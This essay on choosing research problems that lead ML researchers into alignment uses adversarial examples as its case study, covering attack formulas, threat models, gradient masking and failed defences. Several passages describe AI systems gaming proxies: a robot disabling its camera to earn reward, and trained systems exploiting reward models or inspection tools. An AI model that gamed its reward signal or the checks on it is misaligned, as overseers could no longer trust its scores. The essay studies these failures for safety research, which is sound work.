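# How to choose research problems that lead machine-learning researchers toward AI alignment

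## What a bridge problem is and what it should be tested for

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Many of the people with the skills to work on it are in machine learning, the field that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules. For about a decade, people worried about alignment have tried to attract these researchers with problems that look like ordinary machine learning. These are bridge problems. Newcomers can start on them with the skills they already have, and the proposers hope the work will lead them on to alignment. The proposers mostly used other terms, such as "concrete" problems or problems "ready for research".

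### Why start from familiar problems

It is hard to start working on alignment directly. People train models by supervising them, which means that a person, or a measure that stands in for a person's judgement, marks outputs as better or worse. The forum essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that people can no longer supervise models reliably once the models outdo them. In 2016, a researcher worried by this had few models that outdid people to experiment on, and much of the public discussion concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines.

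In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled hearing researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI insist on discussing only short-term issues. But when they described their own work, they kept raising control, transparency and bias, which are also long-term issues. Conn's guests were Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who asked most of the questions, and Dario Amodei, who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI. Amodei had read warnings about machines smarter than people and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study failures in the kinds of system that researchers were building. He described a "middle space" between far-future thinking and a technical literature scattered across unrelated applications.

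*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed five problems "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. It may also switch off its own camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Neither failure requires superintelligence, and the paper argued that extreme scenarios tend to produce speculative discussions that lack precision. The whole strategy depends on the paper's prediction that the same basic difficulties would matter more as AI systems grew more capable.

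Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) later made a similar invitation to machine-learning researchers, offering four problems that included both robustness (withstanding hazards) and alignment (steering systems). Yet good entry points remained scarce. Anthropic's Alignment Science team wrote in 2025 that it often met AI researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk but didn't know what research they could do now that developers would find useful later.

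### A panda and a gibbon

Adversarial examples were an early candidate for a bridge problem. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker, or an optimizer (a program that searches for whatever scores best), has chosen to make a model err. Goodfellow (2018) noted that the field has no standard definition and preferred one that requires an attacker's intent.

The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier called GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

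The trick runs training in reverse. To train a classifier, a programmer adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, so as to lower a cost, J, that is high when the network gets the label wrong. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture so as to raise the cost. For a picture x with correct label y, calculus gives the direction in which each pixel value should move, and the attacker moves every value by the same small amount:

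η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the added pattern and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Such a small change works because its effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a simple unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by εmn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an ε of 0.007 changes the sum by roughly 1,050 times the average size of a weight, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple unit to share its weakness.

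Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and found that the same pattern could also fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had still not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared what the classifiers had learned to a Potemkin village, a façade that is convincing only on ordinary pictures.

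OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explicitly connected adversarial examples to alignment. It described the hard question in AI safety as how to get agents much more intelligent than people to behave as their designers intended, and argued that adversarial examples show even simple algorithms already failing to do so. The problem was attractive to newcomers because it offered public image collections, a free software library of attacks, and an error rate to reduce. In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it during training, to cut the error rate on attacked images of handwritten digits from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent.

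### Safety gains, and gains that would have come anyway

Even if a researcher makes a model safer by some measure, it matters whether the next, better model would have shown the same improvement without that work.

The idea behind this concern is older than modern machine learning. Bostrom called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. They should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences before self-replicating nanomachines. An advance that helps attack and defence equally is generally neutral for security.

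Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, so he did not use the principle to argue for slowing AI. He thought superintelligence could help with other risks and that its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway. Two people can therefore accept the principle and disagree completely about what to work on, because they predict different effects. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) made this dependence on predictions explicit in *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their version of the principle, which takes low-emission energy as its precedent, is useful in practice only where people can both foresee a technology's impact and change its timing. They think this is sometimes possible. *Differential technology development*, a post about an earlier version of the work, mentions "differential progress" as a name they considered.

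Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the idea to individual research projects. One researcher might make a model safer without changing its general capabilities (broad abilities such as reasoning, prediction and planning), while another makes it both safer and more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the added capability a capabilities externality, or capability spillover. A more capable model can avoid more accidents but also do more damage, so the second researcher's overall effect on safety is unclear. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise safety disproportionately. They point out that in ordinary computing, people can readily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as capabilities and safety are in AI, a company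 could present its work on speed as security research.

Some invented numbers show how much the distinction can matter. Say that across existing models, every 10 extra points on a general test of knowledge and reasoning come with 5 extra points on a safety test. One team's method adds 6 points of safety and 10 of general ability. Any equally improved model would have brought 5 of those 6, so the differential gain is a single point. Another team adds 4 points of safety and no general ability, and all 4 are differential. The team with the less impressive headline has done more. (This assumes that the safety test measures something worth having, which no amount of arithmetic can establish.)

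### Five tests

The following five tests come from critics of research on adversarial robustness (how well a model keeps working on inputs designed to make it fail), from writing on differential progress and risk analysis, and from research programmes designed to attract newcomers. No single author has listed them together. Applying each test requires evidence, because argument alone settles little in this area. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with plausible cases for and against whole fields of safety research. For example, one can argue that alignment work is essential because a capable system with the wrong goal is worse than an incapable one. One can also argue that it is capability research under another name, because people prefer smarter models and training on their preferences makes models smarter.

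A problem is relevant if the failure it studies could contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers can mistake a vivid failure for an important one because the same words fit both. "The system did something its designers did not intend" describes a mislabelled panda as well as a disaster. Evidence of relevance would be a threat model, meaning a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, or, for accidents, a traceable path from the failure to the harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika think that requiring a direct path is too strict, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as competitive pressure or the expense of adding a safety feature, and research can reduce those too. They are right about accidents, but accepting indirect paths is risky in practice, since researchers can claim that almost any safety project improves the culture of the field.

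A flaw that is relevant now may be gone in two years, so researchers should check separately whether a problem will persist in much more capable systems. If it won't, a field may work on defects that only one generation of systems has. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to become more likely as agents learned by trial and reward, worked in more complex settings and acted with less supervision. They also noted that an agent may need some sophistication before it can cheat its reward in a dangerous way. But in the conversation that Conn hosted, Amodei also told Baum that he hoped later systems would have more common sense, which alone would prevent many accidents such as a robot knocking over a vase. Measuring the same failure in successively stronger systems can show whether it persists, and the most informative measurements come from systems that already outperform people at the task.

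A bridge problem should also be tested for spillover, because solving it may make models more capable in general. Work counted as safety research would then speed up the systems whose safety is in doubt. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring the change in both the safety score and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image test or reward in video games. Sometimes this means splitting up a goal. Making a model more truthful, for example, can mean making it more accurate, which is a capability, or making it more honest about what it already represents as true. Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the objection that some safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers must help build them. They answer that others will build those systems anyway, and that plenty of neglected problems can be studied without them. That answer holds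 only if the neglected problems are also the relevant ones.

Researchers pursue the scores they can see, so a bridge problem also needs feedback that rewards real progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a problem as more tractable if it has benchmarks and researchers are improving on them, and by that standard defences against adversarial examples looked tractable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on an effect that made common attacks fail without removing the weakness. A rising score is therefore poor evidence of progress by itself. Better evidence comes from skilled outsiders who know exactly how a method works and try to break it, and from how long a false success lasts before someone exposes it.

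Finally, a bridge problem has to lead the people who start on it to harder alignment questions, such as scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. A problem can sound close to alignment without doing this. Career records could test whether it does, provided someone compares the entrants with similar researchers who never entered, because people already curious about alignment may be the ones who choose such problems. A quicker check is whether the next obstacle in the problem is itself an alignment question, since anyone who persists will then run into it. In the panda example, the next obstacle after a defence is usually a stronger attack, and a person can spend a career on attacks and defences. OpenAI's 2017 post encouraged readers to design defences and to consider joining the company, but it suggested no problem to move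 on to afterwards.

### Results and recruits

Relevance, persistence, spillover and feedback mainly help judge whether the work will produce useful results, while the path onward helps judge whether it will produce alignment researchers. Proposals often don't distinguish these two aims. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Adversarial Robustness Research* records a recommended grant of $330,792 over three years for early-career work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". A grant like that could succeed through its findings, through what the researcher does later, or both, and evaluating it afterwards would require different evidence for each.

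A bridge problem is meant to lead researchers into alignment, so it should be tested for whether they go on to work there. Imagine that two hundred graduate students enter a contest to catch errors in AI-written summaries of medical records. The winning program catches dangerous omissions and hospitals adopt it, but nearly all of the students take jobs in medical software and none go into alignment. Now suppose instead that the winning program merely exploits a formatting quirk in the test records, so no hospital can use it, but a dozen students start to wonder how anyone would check the summaries if the model understood medicine better than the doctors did. They spend the next several years on scalable oversight. The contest may still have been worthwhile as recruitment, because the field is so small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which appeared in 2023, repeated an estimate of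 only 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers.

The two aims also interact. If a bridge problem advances general capabilities, attracting more people to it makes that spillover worse. And newcomers learn what counts as progress from the scores they are given, so if those scores are misleading, even the people who go on to work on alignment may bring bad habits with them.

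## Small changes to images: was the problem relevant to catastrophe?

The panda image was a curiosity until researchers agreed on rules for producing more pictures like it. The rules let them compare attacks and defences by a single number, and a large literature focused on that number. How this work relates to catastrophe depends on why the small changes are supposed to matter. Some people saw them as a security threat, others as an unsolved puzzle, and others as practice for a later problem in alignment. The standard rules suit only one of these reasons well, because each requires something different of the problem.

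### The rules of the game

In the standard problem, an attacker receives an ordinary picture and may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels the result.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what the defender is trying to do:

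min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. A picture x has the correct label y, and δ is the attacker's change to it. S is the set of permitted changes, here every change that alters no value in x by more than ε. L is the loss, like J in the panda formula, and θ is again the network's internal numbers. The attacker picks the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible (the max). E averages this worst loss over pictures drawn from D, the population of pictures the classifier will be given, and the defender chooses θ to make that average as small as possible (the min).

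The formula takes the worst case over changes to each picture but averages over the pictures, so a classifier can score well and still fail on some pictures every time.

Nobody can compute the attacker's best move exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeating the panda calculation in small steps, pulling the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeded it. They then trained the network on the resulting pictures. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, their model labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8 per cent of pictures attacked with a budget of 8/255. A similar network with ordinary training reached 95.2 per cent on unaltered pictures. Handwritten digits were much easier. With a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1, accuracy was 98.8 per cent without an attack and 89.3 per cent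 under the strongest attack they tried.

This formula is attractive because it describes a guarantee. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can work, including attacks not yet invented. But the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues meant S to stand in for the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and they said that better definitions of "looks the same" were an important direction for later work.

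A limit on how much each pixel can change is a poor measure of what people notice. If you slide a picture of black text on white paper one pixel to the left, a reader will hardly notice, but values along the edges of the letters change by 255 steps, almost 32 times the usual limit. Raising the limit doesn't solve this. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that with a limit above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform gray rectangle, which no classifier could label.

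### Who would attack like this?

Many papers that proposed defences claimed to improve security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined that claim by looking for the attackers these defences were meant to stop. Goodfellow, one of its five authors, had done much to start the field with his panda example.

They began by asking what an attacker wants. Some attackers need a specific error, such as a cat labelled as a dog, while others are happy with any error. Attackers also differ in what they know. One may have the model's internal numbers and training data, and another may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. The order of play matters too, because a defender who sees the attack first can collect examples of it and retrain. Finally, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers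 by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | A realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Someone banned from a building disguises their face to get past cameras and guards |
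| Any input that carries some required content | A spammer gets an advertisement through an email filter |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The standard problem comes closest to the top row, which is the only row without a case. The pirate has no reason to hide the changes, since viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with odd cropping or a large border. A spammer usually has no original picture to change and can draw a new one from scratch.

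Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples used in defence papers. The most common was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. But a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This defeats every classifier and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. If a traffic camera misread a doctored licence plate, the photograph would just go to a human reviewer. People who write malicious software can change their programs however they like, as long as the programs still do their damage. Stealth is sometimes useful, for instance by delaying detection, but an attacker who can't manage it will usually do something less stealthy.

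They then attacked the handwritten-digit model from Mądry and colleagues without keeping to the budget. They changed only the background, leaving each digit readable, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. In a cruder attack, they drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. This required no information about the model, and half the time it succeeded within about six tries.

The crudest attack is to submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it often raises the error rate on unaltered pictures. With the CIFAR10 figures above, the attacker would need about 21 pictures on average against the ordinary network and about 8 against the defended one.

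Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what to conclude from this, and the paper gives his view separately. He thought the number of errors usually mattered less for security than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them, so designers should estimate how often they will face an attacker. In an example he cited, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. This is a sensible way to choose a defence, but it still depends on attackers staying within the budget.

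Evidence from later years mostly supports the sceptics. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) was written by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. Apruzzese and colleagues criticised Gilmer and colleagues for concentrating on images and neural networks and for covering only work from before 2018. But they also reported that actual attackers tend to use simple tactics, and that people who defend real systems give adversarial examples low priority. The head of AI at Sophos, another security company, said the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can turn out varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not optimizing an adversarial example. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63 per cent still concentrated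 on images.

Ad blocking is perhaps the nearest thing to a real case. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, noted that advertisers alter pixels to get past blockers trained on earlier advertisements. Even there, the altered advertisement can look different as long as it is still effective.

The security argument therefore needs a plausible attacker, but almost nobody has encountered one who follows the small-change rule. Replacing the rule with a realistic one would make the work better security research. It wouldn't by itself make the work relevant to catastrophe, because realistic attacks can include spam and pirated boxing matches, which are real problems but don't threaten civilization.

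### A puzzle instead of a threat

An unsolved research problem doesn't have to describe a real threat. Researchers often adopt assumptions they know are false, because a simplified case is easier to understand. People in machine learning are usually aware of this when they discuss adversarial examples, but journalists and policymakers often aren't, and the security language in the papers made this harder for them to see.

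Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, argued for studying the puzzle in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. One well-known attack makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole. Carlini said that this isn't a real threat but points to something fundamental: how easy it is to make machine-learning models work arbitrarily badly. In slides on attacks that matter, Carlini (2021) encouraged work on real systems with realistic threat models, but also wrote, "I don't care if a defense is robust," and cared instead about whether the field learned something new.

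The change has to be small for this purpose. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, so the error shows that the classifier relies on different evidence from the person. If someone painted a gibbon over the panda, we would learn nothing from the new label. The argument doesn't need an attacker, so the fallen stop sign is not an objection to it. The 2024 forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* expresses the same worry as Goodfellow and colleagues' Potemkin village, that a machine trained to recognize birds may have learned an alien category that includes many obvious non-birds.

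Researchers have learned a good deal from working on the puzzle. The post describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network entirely on adversarial examples. In a simplified version, the training set would contain birds altered so that a classifier labels them bicycles, and bicycles altered so that it labels them birds, all with the classifier's labels attached. Every label would look wrong to a person, yet the resulting network does well on ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles. The faint patterns must therefore be real clues to what is in a picture, although people don't use them.

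Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo got a more encouraging result, also described in the post. They used adversarial training to make classifiers resist small changes, then attacked them with larger ones. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The largest attacks had a size of 30, while two typical photographs in their collection differ by about 130. The attacks that changed the classifiers' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Training on small changes had apparently made the classifiers respond to features closer to those people respond to. This is relevant to alignment because it is evidence about whether a machine can learn a human category closely enough for people to rely on it.

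But the field only needed to prove once that this kind of failure exists, and it had done so by 2014. The puzzle can justify experiments that explain the failure, such as the two above, or a defence that works for an interesting reason, but it gives little reason to produce another defence that gains two points at 8/255. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the small-change rule in the 2014 panda paper was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions essentially trained directly on the score, and they didn't seem to carry over.

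### Practice for protecting proxies

The third reason comes from alignment itself. People can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so developers often train one on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. One such proxy is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how much people would like an output. A second system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes errors like the one on the panda image, the second system may learn to produce outputs that score very highly but that people would hate.

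FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The paper distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. The danger is that the main system exploits a helper. The main system doesn't have to be malicious or even clever to do this, because the "adversary" can be the ordinary training process, which strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

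How likely a main system is to exploit its helper's mistakes depends on the method. FAR.AI judged the risk to be high when the main system learns from a reward model, because exploiting the reward model's mistakes is one way to earn a high reward. A system that only learns to imitate human examples has much less incentive to exploit anything. Tools that inspect a finished system fall between the two. They don't supply a training signal, but if developers use their results to decide which training runs to abandon, that selection somewhat favors systems that exploit the tools' mistakes. FAR.AI acknowledged that these ratings are subjective.

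Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the same reason for listing adversarial robustness among their research directions for reducing existential risk. They hoped that if gaming a proxy became hard enough, the optimizer would pursue the intended goal instead, because that would be an easier way to get a high score.

This argument depends on a learned model and a powerful search for its mistakes, and the image problem has both. It doesn't depend on the changes being small, because a system trained on a reward model can build an answer from nothing, as the spammer builds a picture, rather than adjust a good answer by 8/255. It doesn't depend on images either, though they are a convenient place to practise. In a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that methods for finding errors in image models were already extremely strong, while attacks on text were weaker, so images offered a preview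 of defending against powerful optimizers. They also listed the objection that little knowledge seemed to pass between robustness research on images and on text. If that is right, practising on images may not help much.

FAR.AI was more excited about alignment methods that would still work with exploitable proxies than about protecting the proxies, partly because many researchers had already worked on robustness and made only modest progress. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument about proxies and still not recommend that a newcomer work on defences.

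### How the problem could have been rewritten

If researchers had tested the problem for relevance at the start, they would have kept the search for errors but changed most of the other rules. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed the changes: the defender may not foresee the attack, the attack may be large and plainly visible, and there may be nobody present to notice that an input looks strange.

Kang and colleagues had already made the first two changes for images in 2019. They wrote four new attacks, which add fog, snow, striped noise or image-compression distortions. Each attack adjusts its effect to cause as many errors as possible. They combined these with two older attacks and asked researchers not to train on any of the six, so that a defence could do well only by resisting attacks it hadn't been trained on.

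Their score compares a model with specialists. For each attack, they added up the model's accuracy at six strengths and divided the total by what models trained against that very attack achieved. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as the specialists. They trained networks on small pixel changes with different budgets and obtained these results:

| Training budget (out of 255) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score on small pixel changes | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
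|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small changes clearly helped against other attacks, up to a point. When the budget for those changes rose from 8 to 16, the standard score rose by 6.5 points but the average on unforeseen attacks fell by 4.7. A team that watched only the standard score would have reported progress. In the same year, Hendrycks and Gilmer argued in a comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues that researchers needed to expand what they meant by "robustness". Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

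The remaining change, removing the human observer, is much harder. Kang and colleagues still required that a person would give the altered picture its original label, so they always knew the right answer. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that adversarial training needs both a description of the permitted attacks and correct labels for the attacked inputs, and that neither is available for a proxy for human values. The optimizer may produce a plan unlike any that people have judged before. Asking people to judge each such plan is slow, and some plans might fool them too.

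The small-change rule avoids this difficulty. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after each pixel value changes by up to 8/255, so the original label applies to every permitted picture and a computer can score millions of attacks without people checking the labels. Gilmer and colleagues saw this as a legitimate use of the rule. But the rule that made the problem so easy to work on also did most to separate it from any plausible catastrophe. A designer who removes the rule to make the problem more relevant has to find another source of correct answers or give up much of the fast feedback that attracted newcomers.

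### A stricter version of the test

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* includes technical research that, if it succeeds, could help reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI "to extremely low levels". Work on keeping self-driving cars from colliding or making AI systems more competent qualifies only as part of a "coherent plan" to generalize it and apply it to existential risk.

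Under this definition, a defence that protects cars from doctored stop signs doesn't qualify, even if it works perfectly. A defence against small pixel changes could qualify if its designers intended it for reward models, but they would have to explain how a method that relies on known labels and a known limit on the size of the changes would work without either. The argument about proxies gives a reason for the research but doesn't explain this.

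Hendrycks and Mazeika's objection to requiring a direct path also applies here, because work on image robustness could help indirectly. It could make safety features cheaper, so that developers include them more often. Fixing some weaknesses makes an attack harder even if others remain. Methods developed before a crisis are also available when people suddenly want them.

The objection is fair, but it supports some defences more than others. In the results from Kang and colleagues, training with a budget of 8 lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 7 points. A method that gave the same protection against unforeseen attacks while losing only 2 points would reduce the performance sacrificed for safety, and anyone could check the claim. The 2022 forum post also proposed that robustness research helps to build a safety community, but this is much harder to check and depends on what the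 recruits do next. The Future of Life Institute's definition is broader than it may look, because it includes benchmarks that make it easier for the AI community to work on problems that matter for existential risk. A test of unforeseen attacks could reasonably count as one of those benchmarks, and it fits the definition better than another defence tuned to 8/255 does.

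## Defences that failed when re-tested: did feedback reward real progress?

The fast feedback that came with the small-change rule is only useful if scores rise when the work improves. In adversarial robustness, scores often rose without any real improvement. Researchers kept publishing defences with impressive scores, and outsiders who re-tested them repeatedly found that they didn't work.

### Why a defence should be easy to check

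The panda attack ran training in reverse, using the same software. That software calculates gradients, which show which way to adjust the network's numbers or the picture's pixels. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini concluded that anyone who can train a model can attack it. This surprised Carlini, who came from computer security, because compiled programs have no gradients that lead to their bugs, so people have to hunt for them one at a time. Carlini claimed to be able to tell within two days whether a new image defence worked.

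Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers can only estimate it, by running an attack and counting the pictures that are still labelled correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that picture, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have fooled it. The estimate can therefore be too high but never too low, and a weak attack gives a higher score than a strong one would.

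In most papers, the people who searched for attacks on a defence had also proposed it. Even honest authors could stop too early, because once a new defence withstood their attacks, they had a publishable result and little reason to spend another month trying to break it.

### Masked gradients

Some defences make a network's errors hard to find with gradient-based attacks but don't remove them. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

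Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of 2 and a wrong label a score of 1. The standard formula turns these into a probability for the correct label:

p = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which label the network picks for any picture, so every adversarial example that existed before still exists. But p is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The slope of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, which is now practically zero, so the attacker's program finds no direction that changes the loss and makes no progress. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published defence. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero, and the standard attack was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to measure the defence's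 robustness much more accurately.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes other causes. A defence may include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. It may alter the picture at random, so the slope changes on every run. It may also pass the picture through so many calculations in a row that the slope shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. An attacker can usually get around these obstacles, for example by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step or averaging the slope over many runs.

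Authors can also check for warning signs themselves. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single step. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If the attacker can change the image without limit, the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace it with a picture of something else. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty and the robustness score can't be trusted.

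Checks like these help, but the more demanding standard is an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker studies a particular defence and designs an attack for it.

### Two rounds of re-testing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this for nine conference defences in 2018. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Within each paper's limits on attackers, they completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on masked gradients and partially broke the seventh. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent for four of the seven, to 5 and 9 per cent for two, and to 55 per cent for one. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the new attacks didn't contradict what they had claimed for it.

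The field seemed to learn from this, but later defences still failed when re-tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive evaluation in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, dropped any that seemed likely to fail for the same reason as another, and reported on every one they picked. All thirteen fell short of their published accuracy, and most added no robustness.

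Tramèr and colleagues told the researchers who built each defence about the attacks beforehand. One group didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many authors had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Others had chosen to maximize a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the network, so even a perfect search could have failed to find an input that fooled it. Tramèr and colleagues called the fault "methodological rather than technical". The papers did have sections labelled as adaptive attack evaluations, and reviewers accepted them.

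One of the thirteen defences shows how little the 2018 result had changed practice. In each layer of the network, it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and its slope is useless to an attacker. The defence was designed to have this effect, two years after *Obfuscated Gradients* had explained why it gives no protection, and a leading conference accepted it. The best recorded attack reduces its accuracy to 7.4 per cent.

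Tramèr and colleagues didn't choose their thirteen defences at random, so we can't infer from them what share of all defences fail. But expert reviewers had approved these papers. At least the false successes didn't last long, since twelve of the thirteen papers dated from 2019 or 2020. The errors were found because a few specialists were willing to spend their time breaking other people's defences.

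### A standard attack and a public ranking

Croce and Hein tried to make the check less dependent on such specialists. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed on. Two of them follow the slope in steps, like Mądry and colleagues' attack, but adjust the step size as they go. In one of these two, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, which defeats the accidental trick described above. The third attack looks for the smallest change that works, and the fourth doesn't use slopes at all.

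AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a defence's author can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, without adapting it to individual defences. With a version that used slightly more compute, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case. Even with the basic version, accuracy was more than 10 per cent lower than reported for 13 models.

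Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, but Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried to combine the two approaches in a public ranking. They run AutoAttack on each defence themselves instead of accepting reported figures, invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found. To keep the automatic test reliable, they exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, whose answers vary at random, or which run their own search while classifying. They admit that this could bias the ranking, because a good defence might be among those excluded.

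The need for outside attacks is easy to see in three entries on RobustBench. In each case, researchers took a network that was already on the list and added a new component to it:

| Added component | Starting network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
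| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions are improvements when tested with AutoAttack alone, and the first would hold the record. Under stronger attacks, all three score below the networks they started from. The comparison is slightly unfair because the starting networks may not have faced equally determined attackers, but they also lack the parts that made AutoAttack unreliable. AutoAttack is a fixed test that exposed dozens of false claims in 2020, yet relying on it led to new ones a year later.

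### How far the record has moved

The ranking can show whether the surviving defences have improved. These are the best results by year on the CIFAR10 photographs, with a budget of 8/255. All but the last come from a copy of RobustBench saved in April 2026 and use the lowest accuracy anyone had found for each defence.

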